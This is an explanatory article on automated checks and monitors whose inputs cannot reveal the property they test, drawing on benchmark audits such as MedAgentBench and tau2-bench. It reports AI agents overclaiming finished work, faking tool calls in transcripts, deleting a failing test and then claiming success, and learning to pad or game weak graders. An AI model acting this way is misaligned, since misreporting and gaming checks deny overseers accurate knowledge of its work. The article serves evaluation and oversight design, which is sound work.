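# Automated checks whose inputs cannot reveal what they test

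## When a check's input cannot show what the check is for

An automated check is a procedure that reads some input and returns a verdict, usually pass or fail, without a person looking at the case. Checks have different names depending on how the verdict is used. A grader scores finished work, as in a benchmark for AI models. A gate allows or blocks an action. A monitor tracks a running system and sends an alert when it detects a problem. Software tests are also automated checks, as are LLM judges, which are large language models used to do the checking.

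A check is meant to determine a target property, such as whether code works or a report is complete. It usually cannot observe that property directly and has only its input, meaning everything it reads when deciding, after any truncation or summarising. If a good case and a bad case produce the same input, the check cannot tell them apart, whether it is a ten-line script or the best model available. Ordinary inaccuracy is a different problem with different remedies, though the two are easy to confuse from the outside.

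### A gate that looks for a file

Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, has to write a twelve-part report and save it as report.md. An automated check passes the run if report.md exists. Out of 100 runs, 60 end with all twelve parts written.

If every run saves the file, the gate passes all 100. Seeing a pass should not change one's estimate that a given run is 60% likely to be complete. The 40 incomplete runs are false passes, bad cases that the check accepts. There are no false fails (good cases that the check rejects), which probably helps keep a gate like this in use, because nobody complains about a gate that never blocks good work.

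If 10 of the 40 incomplete runs crash before saving a report, the gate rejects those 10 and passes the other 90. Of those 90, 60 are complete, so the probability that a passing run is complete rises to 67%. A fail now proves that a run is incomplete, because only runs with no report fail. But the gate still cannot distinguish the 30 incomplete runs that pass from the 60 complete ones.

Finally, the gate could receive the full text of the report and the list of required parts. That is enough to tell whether the report is complete, if "complete" means only that all twelve parts are there with something written in each. But the gate can still pass incomplete reports if its rule only counts headings. If 25 of the 40 incomplete reports have all twelve headings with blank space under some of them, 85 runs pass, and 71% of those are complete.

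The percentages are close, 67 and 71, but the two gates need different fixes. Counting the words under each heading would bring the heading-counting gate to 100%, and in general a better judge is worth using when the input already contains the evidence. A gate that checks only whether a file exists needs a different input, because no rule or model can learn anything more from that fact. Where some runs do crash, it makes sense to keep the old gate as a crash detector, with an accurate name such as "file saved", and add a second check for the 30 bad runs it passes.

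A check's input is sufficient if it differs whenever two cases deserve different verdicts. Otherwise, no rule can avoid every error. Whether an input is sufficient depends on the property being checked. A report's full text is enough to check whether the report is complete, but it would not be if "complete" also meant that the figures are right.

### What real checks read

Microsoft's *Grader*, a documentation page for a tool that scores agents' runs, describes a check in working software that resembles the file gate. This grader, called file-exists, searches the run's working folder for names that match a pattern. If it finds at least one, it passes and attaches the label "correct", without opening the file. This is fine if the target property is that the agent created a file named add.test.js, which is the page's own example. It becomes a problem when someone later reads "correct" as a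 judgment of the tests inside.

*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026), a benchmark of AI agents on professional design work, applied two kinds of check to the same outputs. A structural check covered the files' presence, readability, number, dimensions and format, and all 60 scored runs on the core tasks got full marks. Semantic checks, in which a language model compared the work with the client's brief, flagged at least one violation in 18 of the 60 runs (13 of 32 for one agent, 5 of 28 for the other). The 18 is a rough figure, because no expert confirmed the flags and the model by default saw at most ten output images per core task. Whatever the true number, the structural score cannot separate good runs from bad ones, because it was the same for every run.

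Replacing a crude rule with an LLM judge does not solve the problem if the judge's input lacks the same information. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for keeping agents at work on long tasks, uses an LLM judge to decide whether a task is finished. Its prompt sensibly tells the judge to rely on the contents of the files and not on the agent's own summary. But it also tells the judge not to fail a task just because some files appear only as a filename and a size, on the grounds that this is a display limitation and the file has content. For those files, the judge has little more to go on than the file gate did. The instruction is reasonable, because without it the judge would presumably reject a lot of good work whose preview was missing. But it reduces false fails by allowing more false passes, and a stronger model given the same prompt would face the same tradeoff.

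How much a check loses this way is measurable if the truth is computable. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, arranged for that with access policies, which allow or block a request on the basis of ten features such as the tool and the user's role. A model explains a decision by citing the features behind it, and the researchers can calculate exactly which features those are. They then counted how often a cheaper check prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half:

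| What the check does | Prefers the worse explanation |
|---|---|
| Reads only the decision word, "allow" or "block" | 50.4% |
| Asks only whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 20.8% |
| Reads every cited feature, misreading each with 5% probability | 4.3% |
| Reads every cited feature, misreading each with 30% probability | 30.8% |

Checking for the decision word does no better than chance because faithful and unfaithful explanations both contain it. Checking whether the cited features are sufficient is somewhat informative but misses padding, so an explanation that cites everything scores better than a precise one. In the last row, a check that read good evidence carelessly did worse than one that read thin evidence consistently, so we can't tell from an error rate alone whether a check has thin evidence or reads its evidence carelessly. These two faults can also be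 hard to separate. The check that misses padding starts from the full list of cited features but discards what would expose the padding, so Arunkumar and colleagues recommend adding a term to the formula that penalises irrelevant citations.

For checks on agents, the choice of input is often between the transcript and the environment state. The transcript contains the agent's messages and tool calls. The environment state is what is true in the system the agent acted on, such as its files and database records. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying it has booked the flight, when what matters is whether a reservation exists in the database. A grader that reads only the closing message has the same input whether or not the reservation exists.

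*StateAct* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer, bases its gate on this distinction. When the agent tries to finish, a separate process receives the task instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plans or reasons for stopping. It must find the spreadsheet or calendar entry that the task names and inspect what the machine has saved. Evidence in a side file that the agent made for itself does not count. If the gate finds a gap, it sends the agent back to fix it, up to three times.

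### Two older versions of the problem

Software testers know a version of this as the test oracle problem. An oracle is the part of a test that decides whether the program's output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define the problem as distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to do this. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, explain the difficulty with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To judge that correct, the oracle must already have the rule that century years are leap years only if they divide by 400. If the code lacks the rule, it returns true, and a tool that writes tests by recording what the code does will produce a test that expects true, so the faulty code passes. *On the Risks of using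 LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that tests written by language models are prone to this, capturing what a program does instead of what its makers intended. Just over half of the LLM-based oracles that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. They point out that "LLM as a judge" describes how a verdict is reached but not what could be cited to justify it.

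The corresponding idea in measurement is construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the thing it names. It comes from psychological testing, where traits such as personality cannot be observed directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nonetheless tend to report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself. Insufficient input can undermine construct validity, as can a bad definition of "reasoning" or an odd sample of questions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, describe a customer-service benchmark, τ-bench, that includes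 deliberately impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which the agent should recognise and decline. An agent that returned nothing got the same credit on these requests as one that knew the ticket rules, and it scored 38% on the airline tasks, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

### How a pass loses its value

In the version of the file gate where a quarter of the incomplete runs crash, the chance that a passing run has a complete report depends on the agent, even though the gate is the same. If an agent completes 80 runs in 100, 5 of the other 20 crash and 95 runs pass, so a passing run has an 84% chance of a complete report. If an agent completes only 20 runs in 100, 20 of the other 80 crash and 80 runs pass, so the chance is 25%.

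The same arithmetic applies to medical tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the more common a disease is, the more likely it is that a positive test indicates it, and treats the test's own hit rates as stable for practical purposes. But *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) says that a test developed where a disease is common will typically catch a smaller share of the cases in a population where it is rarer. The file gate's hit rate seems even less stable. It catches one bad run in four because of how this agent happens to fail, and it would catch none if a new version stopped quietly at part nine instead of crashing.

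Training can reliably make a pass less informative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) sets out to formalise the popular form of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists several mechanisms behind the law, including that optimisation pushes cases outside the range where the measure and the goal went together. If a developer rewards passes at the file gate, an agent that first saves an empty report.md will always pass. The 10 runs that used to crash without a file now leave one behind, so all 100 pass, and the probability that a report is complete after a pass drops from 67% back to 60%, even though no report has become worse. Selecting the candidate agent with the most passes would favour the same habit without any training.

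Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, produced a much more drastic case. They trained a small language model to turn six digits into twelve using a rule table, and rewarded it through a check that read only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and at least one of the first ten wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. Before this training, the check accepted 69.5% of answers and 30.5% of all answers were correct. About 44% of accepted answers were therefore correct, so acceptance was some evidence of correctness. After twenty rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had planted the shortcut and had already shown the model examples of copying, so little can be inferred about ordinary training from the speed of the collapse. Acceptance rose and correctness fell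 in all five repetitions.

The access-policy experiments had no planted hint, and the effects were milder. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model against several of their checks while tracking the true quality of its explanations, which started at 0.731 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Under the check that reads only the decision word, the reward reached its maximum almost at once, and the model learned nothing in 137 of 150 training steps. True quality barely changed. Under the check that misses padding, the model learned to pad, citing eight features in one case where three determined the decision. By the end, that check scored the explanations at 0.940, while their true quality had fallen to 0.667. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a second implementation, the harm was several times smaller, and they could not explain why. In a single run with an LLM judge that read the cited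 reasons, the explanations improved to 0.865, about the same as with training on the exact score.

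## Write down the property, the input and who produces each signal

Before running anything, an auditor can write down what the check's verdict should mean, what inputs the check reads, and where each input comes from. Most of this work is reading code. Sometimes it is enough to show that the inputs don't contain enough information to support the verdict.

### The procedure

1. State the target property as a sentence about the world, one that would be true or false even if the check did not exist.
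2. List every field that the check's code reads when it decides.
3. Trace each field to the process that wrote it.
4. Mark whether the field records a state, an attempted action, or a claim by the party being checked.

"The agent succeeded" is too vague a property to check, whereas "the patient's record contains a referral to orthopaedics" can be checked by looking in the record. The wording also determines how much evidence the check needs. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, point out that an agent can get a benchmark question right by working out the answer or by coming across it during the run, and that ordinary scoring gives both the same mark. When they planted a source containing the correct answer, three open models scored 19 to 26 percentage points higher than with a matching source that contained a wrong one. A check that the answer is right needs only the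 answer, but a check that the model can answer from the material provided also needs evidence of what else the agent saw.

The list of fields should come from the code, because people forget things when they work from memory or the documentation. Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026), in *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, found a grader that counted from the computer's current date to decide whether a patient was due for a follow-up CT scan, although the patient data never changed. In 2025 and 2026 it wrongly treated 4 of its 30 cases as needing action, until the researchers froze the date at November 2023.

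Tracing a field to its source often takes more than one step. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the last. On average the agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time and 51% of those given in chains. Gupta attributes the drop to mistakes that agents miss because they declare a request done once their own tests pass. A test runner produces the word "passed", but the result depends on tests the agent wrote. If the agent misunderstood the request, its tests probably contain the same misunderstanding, so the result is less independent than it looks. A single outside message that the work was wrong, followed by one round of repair, raised chain completion to 59%.

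A signal marked as a state shows the condition of something when the check runs, such as a row in a database. An attempted action is a request or a command, such as an operator's order to close a valve, which turns on a control-panel light whether or not the valve closes. A claim is a statement, such as an agent's closing "Done". Even a genuine state can be the wrong one to check, as with the existence of report.md in the file gate.

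A case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) involves all three marks. An agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposed code change that others review before it joins a project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The property is that the branch behind the pull request contains the merged changes, and a check could read any of these fields:

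| Field | Who produces it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" in the final message | The agent | A claim |
| 225 tests passed | The test runner, on the agent's working copy | A state, but of the working copy |
| A push went through | The version-control system, on the agent's command | An action, aimed at the wrong branch |
| Latest commit on the branch behind the pull request | The server that hosts the contributor's copy | The state that the property is about |

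A check that read only the first three fields would pass this run. The record of the push could still help if it included the branch's name and the check compared it with the name of the pull request's branch. Overstated success was the largest group of unfaithful claims in the study (235, or 69%).

### A benchmark that never writes to the patient's record

MedAgentBench tests AI agents on a simulated hospital record system. Of its 300 tasks, 150 only ask for information. The other 150 are action tasks, which may call for a change such as recording a measurement or placing a referral. The agent sends text requests. A GET request reads data, and a POST request should write it.

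*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) traces what happens to a POST request. The benchmark's software checks that the contents are valid JSON, a standard data format, and if so returns the message "POST request accepted and executed successfully" to the agent. It does not pass the request to the record server, and no code in the benchmark performs the write. After the run, the grader searches the transcript for requests that received this message and compares their contents with the expected order.

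For a task that calls for a referral, the property, on a natural reading of "action success rate", is that the patient's record now contains the right referral. The agent writes the contents of the request, which record an attempted action. The benchmark produces the success message, which reads as if the referral were now in the record. But the code only checks that the request can be parsed, so the message is also only evidence of an attempt.

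For 60 of the 150 action tasks, the grader reads only the transcript. For the other 90, it also reads live data from the record server, but it still judges the write from the transcript and never reads the written record back. The live data can't be used to check the write, because the server receives no writes, so its data is the same before and after a run. If the graders had looked for the new record, every task that needs a write would have failed, and someone would presumably have noticed at once.

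The published action success rate therefore measures how often an agent sent a request with the expected contents, or correctly sent none. The rate ranges from 0% to 71.33% for the 12 models in the benchmark's paper, and no record changed in any of those runs.

The maintainers explain in their paper that only GET requests reach the server, because it takes about 90 seconds to start and resetting it after every run that changed something would be slow. They also accurately describe the graders as sanity checks on the contents of POST requests. Someone who reads the methods to find out whether a model can compose a correct order gets a usable answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that simulated environments have to simplify, but they object that the agent receives a false message, which the grader then treats as evidence. They count a simplification as harmless only if the text the agent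 reads discloses it. They do not claim that this fault changed any particular published number, and they reported it to the maintainers on 12 September 2026.

How much the missing write matters depends on whether the server would have accepted the orders. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Patient, Different Order*, a paper with the same lead author, by sending the same order to two addresses that agents had used. The server created the order at the first address and rejected the request as unreadable at the second. Inside the benchmark, the agent gets the same success message either way. In 1,000 runs with two small models, agents sent 189 service requests (the type of order that includes referrals), and the server's store held none afterwards.

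This arrangement could cause false passes, but none of the 251 passing runs in the same experiment had sent an order to an address that the server would refuse. False fails seem more likely, because a real server would return an error when an order went to the wrong address, and a capable agent could then correct the mistake. In MedAgentBench the agent has no reason to try again. The study does not cover larger models, which may rarely make this mistake.

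Mantravadi and colleagues found a different problem in the same benchmark. They ran an agent that finished immediately without reading or sending anything, and it passed 41.7% of 600 tasks from the benchmark's two versions because many of the patients needed no intervention. A small model they trained against the uncorrected graders also learned to do nothing, and within 200 steps it no longer passed any task that required action. Their corrected version has 508 tasks, of which the idle agent passes 8.9%. Its grader still checks a write by the contents of the request, so the correction improves the choice of tasks but doesn't change the source of the evidence.

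These details can get lost when others report a score. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, correctly explains that an action task succeeds when the agent issues the right calls, but describes such tasks in brackets as "modifying the EHR", the electronic health record. It quotes success rates of 91% and 98% for GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's second version. That version improved the agent's tools and instructions but did not change the environment, so these figures presumably also describe requests.

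The opposite assumption can also be wrong. *Cura 1T* (2026), a report on a healthcare model, gives a MedAgentBench success rate of 94%, but its developers used their own software with a running record server, and they describe rejected orders as the main way their model failed. Their writes may well have been real. A benchmark's name doesn't establish what a score measures, so the signals have to be traced again for each version of the software.

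### Tools that do not do what they advertise

Bellibatlu and colleagues audited 34 tools across four benchmarks, including MedAgentBench's write tool. For each tool, they compared the advertised behaviour, mainly the description the agent reads, with what the code does. They wrote out the advertised behaviour as what they call an executable contract, because a program can test its clauses one by one.

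One contract concerns tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. A tool in the phone company's system adds mobile data to a customer's line, and its description says that the line must be active. The researchers turned this sentence into a clause, found a suspended line in the benchmark's data and called the tool on it. The tool should have refused, but it added 40 GB, created an $80 bill and returned a success message. Someone had commented out the code's test for suspended lines.

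The researchers defined six classes of fault:

| Class | What the tool does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | Reports success although the advertised change is absent | MedAgentBench's write |
| Unenforced precondition | Acts although a stated condition is false | tau2-bench's refuel of a suspended line |
| Ignored argument | Leaves the same state whatever value the agent supplies | A car rental tool in AgentDojo, a security benchmark, drops the end time |
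| Partial effect | Makes some of the advertised changes and omits others | AgentDojo marks a calendar event as cancelled but still lists it |
| Invariant break | Breaks a rule that should always hold, after permitted calls | None found |
| Reset leak | Fails to restore the starting state on reset | None found |

They use a separate name, ungrounded oracle, for a grader that decides whether a state changed by relying on a report from the party that was supposed to change it. MedAgentBench has both this fault and a phantom effect. The car rental tool's false success message is convincing because it repeats the end time that the agent requested, which the tool then fails to store.

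The refuel fault matters because tau2-bench grades those tasks from stored data, which is usually the better choice. To test whether its evaluator could distinguish a permitted refuel from a forbidden one, the researchers took the reference solutions of the 1,120 tasks that call the tool. In each, they added steps to suspend the line just before the refuel and resume it just after. All 1,120 runs passed with full marks. The researchers then repaired the tool and replayed the same steps. The tool now rejected the refuel because the line was suspended, so the data never arrived and every run failed.

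So the evaluator depended on the tool to enforce the rule. By the end of one of these runs, the line is active again and has its data, as it would after a permitted refuel. Nothing the evaluator reads shows that the line had been suspended. The stored balance is real state, and it is enough to verify that the customer has the data, but not that the agent added it while the line was active.

The researchers built one such path for each task that calls the tool, so the count of 1,120 was fixed in advance and doesn't measure how often the error occurs. They describe the result as showing only that the error can occur. When they replayed five of the benchmark's own reference solutions for this tool, none included an attempt to refuel an inactive line. In a version that left the line suspended at the end, the repair changed the verdict on only 312 tasks, because in the other 808 the suspension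 itself broke one of the evaluator's conditions.

In the airline tasks, the evaluator compares the final database with one produced by running the reference solution. The tool that cancels a booking never frees the seats, as the maintainers acknowledge in a log message. The reference run uses the same tool, so its database also fails to show those seats as free, and the two can still match. The expected answer is part of the input and needs its own line in the list, with its own source.

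### What an agent's report leaves out

An agent's final report is often the most convenient input for a check, but it is a claim by the agent being checked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench to measure how far such reports agree with transcripts. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. The files fitted within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space.

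The researchers then computed from the tool results which files each agent had seen. They were lenient, and counted a file as touched if even one line that appeared nowhere else had reached the agent. The 1,140 runs divide as follows:

| What happened | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent touched every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and said so | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
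| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Suppose a check uses only the report and fails a run if the report mentions a gap. Assuming that no complete run reports a gap it did not have, the check correctly fails 152 runs and passes the other 988. Of those 988, 366 (37%) touched every file, compared with 32% of all runs, so a pass adds very little evidence that a run was complete. As with the file gate, the figure varies with the agent. Among passing runs, 52% of Claude Opus 5's would be complete, against 23% of GPT-5.6-luna's. A more careful reader of the same reports could do better only if true and false claims of a complete review tend to read differently.

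Each set contained one to four planted defects. Runs that touched every file missed 32% of them, runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and runs that admitted a gap missed 77%. An honest report is therefore no sign of good work, although it does tell the user not to rely on the review. Detection depended on whether the agent had seen the evidence. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% of the time when they had not.

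OverclaimBench itself uses an LLM judge to decide what an agent's report claims. The judge sees the report and a list, computed by ordinary code, of the files whose contents did and did not reach the agent. It does not see the transcript. This input looks sufficient for identifying the report's claims. It would not be sufficient for deciding whether the agent read the files thoroughly, and Smyth and colleagues do not use the judge for that. Among the runs that touched every file, 18% had read less than half of the lines.

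These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers developed the five scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and enlarged the file sets because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They say the rates should not be generalised to all work by agents. Severe cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, the agent announced that it had converted a set of tests after deleting one that it could not get to work. The two figures do not conflict, since an undisclosed gap in a file review need not count as a severe misrepresentation. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular check should probably measure the rate on their own tasks rather than use either figure.

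The agent's own report is still useful. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, compared final reports with the recorded actions and the delivered files. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. An admission of failure also comes from the agent being checked, but it appears to be far better evidence than a claim of success. A check can reasonably fail a run based on the agent's report alone but require other evidence to pass one.

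The transcript alone may also be insufficient. One agent in the same study reported that its final program produced the required output in two test cases. It had run the program, but the delivered file differed from every version that it had run. A check that read only the commands and their results could miss this difference, and one that read only the delivered file could not determine what the agent had tested. To verify the property "the delivered version passed these cases", a check needs the transcript, the delivered file and a way to confirm that the file did not change between testing and delivery.

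The tracing also has to establish who can write to the transcript, because if an agent can fake tool calls in it, the transcript is only another claim by the agent. Usually the software around the agent records the transcript, and the agent can't alter it. But Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of an incident in which agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

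### What automated auditors read

Tracing every field by hand is slow for a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so several groups have built AI systems to audit benchmarks. These auditors are checks too, and their inputs also matter. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which uses a language model to look for contradictions among four inputs for each task: the instruction, the reference solution, the evaluation script and the environment configuration. It can also read an agent's solution and evaluation logs, if these exist.

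This works well for faults that show up as disagreements. In one task, the instruction specified chemical structures in a standard notation, but the evaluation script searched for drug names. In another, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instruction. Human reviewers had missed both faults in several rounds of review. BenchGuard found 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed them. On 50 bioinformatics tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the problems that experts had independently identified, for less than $15.

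Auto Benchmark Audit is described in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026). Its static mode reads the task definition, including the instruction and the tests, and its other mode also reads recorded runs and test results. The static mode found major issues in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. With recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the tool found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers had fixed on their own initiative.

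Both auditors look for graders that accept too much, so they can catch some cases of insufficient input, but they tend not to check the tools. For example, an auditor that compares documents might find nothing wrong with MedAgentBench. The instruction specifies an order, the expected answer contains that order, and the grader checks for it in a request that the software reported as executed. These all agree, and adding transcripts only adds copies of the same success message. The fault is visible only in the code that handles the request, or on the record server afterwards.

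Bellibatlu and colleagues compared the 27 published categories of BenchGuard, Auto Benchmark Audit and a third auditor, and found none for a success message that doesn't match the state it describes. They add that this doesn't establish what the auditors would find in practice. Auto Benchmark Audit is an agent that can open a benchmark's files, so it might find the missing write by reading the right file.

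The researchers' own audit does examine the tool layer, but it relies on other assumptions, above all that the people and AI models who wrote the contracts understood the advertised text correctly. Its automated checker detected only 11 of the 51 faults that the researchers injected into real tools, mostly because its trial calls never reached the altered behaviour, so a tool that passes may still be faulty. Of the eight faults that the main audit confirmed, people found seven by reading source code, and a simple scan of the code found the other. The checker confirmed some of them by running the tools, and later found one more in code that nobody had suspected. For a single check with a handful of fields, reading the code by hand is probably still the most dependable way to complete the list.

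## Look for two cases that look the same to the check but deserve different verdicts

After listing the fields a check reads, an auditor often suspects that they don't contain enough information to decide the verdict. The auditor can confirm this by finding an indistinguishable pair, meaning two possible cases that give the check the same input but deserve different verdicts. For example, a gate that only looks for report.md gets the same input whether the report is finished or half-finished. One such pair proves that the input is insufficient, and the auditor can find it without measuring error rates.

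### The proof

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes this argument the basis of a general theory of evaluation, which also covers monitors and claims that a model lacks an ability. The theory describes an evaluator in two steps. It turns a case into a percept, which is all that it registers about the case, and then computes its reply from the percept alone. For a check, the percept is the input, and the proof takes two lines:

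1. The check computes its verdict from its input, so the verdict is g(input) for some rule g.
2. If two cases give the same input, g returns the same verdict for both, so if they deserve different verdicts, one of the two is wrong.

The choice of g makes no difference, and guessing at random doesn't help much. A check that passes this input with probability p does so in both cases, so it gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

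Conversely, if there are no indistinguishable pairs, all the cases behind a given input deserve the same verdict, and a rule that returns that verdict is never wrong. But that rule may be very hard to find or compute. Mahran similarly says that a model must tell two cases apart to answer both correctly, but that telling them apart is not enough.

Mahran's example is a judge that grades worked solutions. Each solution has a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, which makes twenty possible cases. The judge's rubric uses only the final answer, so the judge sorts the cases into ten pairs, each with one valid and one flawed solution, and gives both solutions in a pair the same verdict. If the verdict is supposed to report whether the reasoning is valid, the judge gets one case in each pair wrong, or ten of the twenty. A longer rubric doesn't help if it still uses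 only the final answer, and neither does asking the same judge several times. Another reader that sees only whether the reasoning is valid would sort the cases into two groups, and the two readers together can tell all twenty apart.

The same ten groups can be enough to test a different property. Suppose the right answer is 7. The judge can report whether a solution's answer is right, but not whether the solution reaches the right answer by valid reasoning, because it can't separate one pair, the valid and the flawed solution that end in 7. If all twenty cases are equally common, this pair causes only one error in twenty. But a capable model will probably end most of its solutions in 7, and then nearly every case the judge sees may belong to this pair.

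### How much a partly informative input allows

An insufficient input can still carry some information, as the file gate's input does when a quarter of the incomplete runs crash before saving anything. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much. It is the largest difference, over all sets of inputs, between how often good cases produce an input in the set and how often bad cases do. TV is 0 if good and bad cases produce every input equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same input.

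The file gate has only two possible inputs, "file" and "no file". Complete runs always leave a file, and incomplete runs leave one 75% of the time, so the total variation (TV) distance between the gate's inputs on complete and incomplete runs is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that any monitor's balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good cases a monitor passes and the share of bad cases it rejects. Each check passes some set of inputs, and its balanced accuracy is 1/2 plus half the gap for that set. The bound follows because no set has a gap larger than TV. So if good and bad cases are equally common, every check has an error rate of at least (1 − TV)/2.

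For the file gate, the minimum is 37.5%. The obvious rule already achieves it, since it makes no errors on complete runs and passes 75% of incomplete ones.

The minimum number of errors depends on the mix of cases. If 60 runs in 100 are complete, the gate makes 30 errors, and no rule makes fewer. If only 20 are complete, the gate makes 60 errors, because 60 of the 80 incomplete runs still leave a file. A rule that rejects everything would make only 20. The file is still some evidence of completeness, but not enough to justify passing a run.

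Some checks return a score instead of a verdict, and people often summarise their performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen good case scores better than a randomly chosen bad one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) shows that the share of failures a detector catches can't exceed its false-alarm rate plus TV. AUROC therefore can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is about 0.72 for the file gate.

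*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) constructs a case where a detector reaches this bound, so TV alone can't give a tighter one. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the formula as the AUROC of the best possible detector, which is not true in general. With the file gate, for example, a complete run scores higher than an incomplete one 25% of the time and ties with it 75% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the AUROC is 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625.

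The difference appears when the gate has to catch more incomplete runs, say 60%. The bound would allow this with false alarms on 35% of complete runs, but the gate would have to reject some saved files at random, which would raise its false alarms to 47% of complete runs. The bound is most useful for testing claims about a check. If someone reports an AUROC of 0.9 for a check that supposedly reads only whether the file exists, either the check is reading something else or the evaluation contains a mistake.

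Mutual information measures the same thing in bits, as the average amount by which reading the input reduces uncertainty about the property. If 60% of runs are complete, the uncertainty before looking is 0.97 bits. Finding no file removes all of it, but this happens in only one run in ten. Finding a file leaves the odds that the run is complete at two to one, or 0.92 bits of uncertainty. On average, checking for the file therefore removes about 0.14 bits.

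| Input | TV | Minimum error, equal odds | AUROC bound | Information at 60% complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File's existence, every run saves one | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| File's existence, a quarter of incomplete runs crash | 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.72 | 0.14 bits |
| Full text and list of required parts | 1 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.97 bits |

These figures are averages over the cases that occur, whereas an indistinguishable pair only has to be possible. If the pair is extremely rare, TV can be very close to 1. Xu similarly notes that TV need not be 0 just because a compliant system and a violating one could both produce some transcript. So finding a pair proves that the input is insufficient, but not that the check is useless. To judge how much the pair matters, one has to measure or assume how often its two members occur.

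### More processing and better inputs

Processing an input can lose evidence that separates two cases, but it can't add any if it uses that input alone. This limits what teams can gain from the common practice of extracting features from an uninformative input or having another model comment on it. By the data-processing inequality, if someone computes Z from X alone, Z can't carry more information about the property than X does. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) uses a version of this for statistical tests, in which a statistic computed from data separates two hypotheses no better than the data do.

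The inequality limits how well the best possible reader can do, and actual readers may do much worse. In Xu's experiments, an assistant serves several customers, and a monitor has to decide from one transcript whether the assistant has given a customer a value from someone else's record. In one version, the leaked value is always of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. TV is 1 and a 20-line program scores 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%.

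Xu then added one sentence telling the monitor to check whether the value was of the right kind. The average for the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The sentence contains no information about any particular case, so the evidence must already have been in the transcript. In a version with a TV of 0, the same sentence made no real difference (50.3% before, 49.2% after). This suggests that an auditor who believes an input contains no relevant evidence can test that belief by trying a better instruction. If the verdicts reliably improve, the input did contain relevant evidence.

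New observations can get past this limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that TV grows with the number of independent samples if it starts above 0. Suppose a batch of ten runs is known to be either all complete or all incomplete, and that incomplete runs crash independently. Ten incomplete runs all leave a file only 5.6% of the time, so TV is 0.94 for the batch, compared with 0.25 for a single run, no matter how many times its file is checked.

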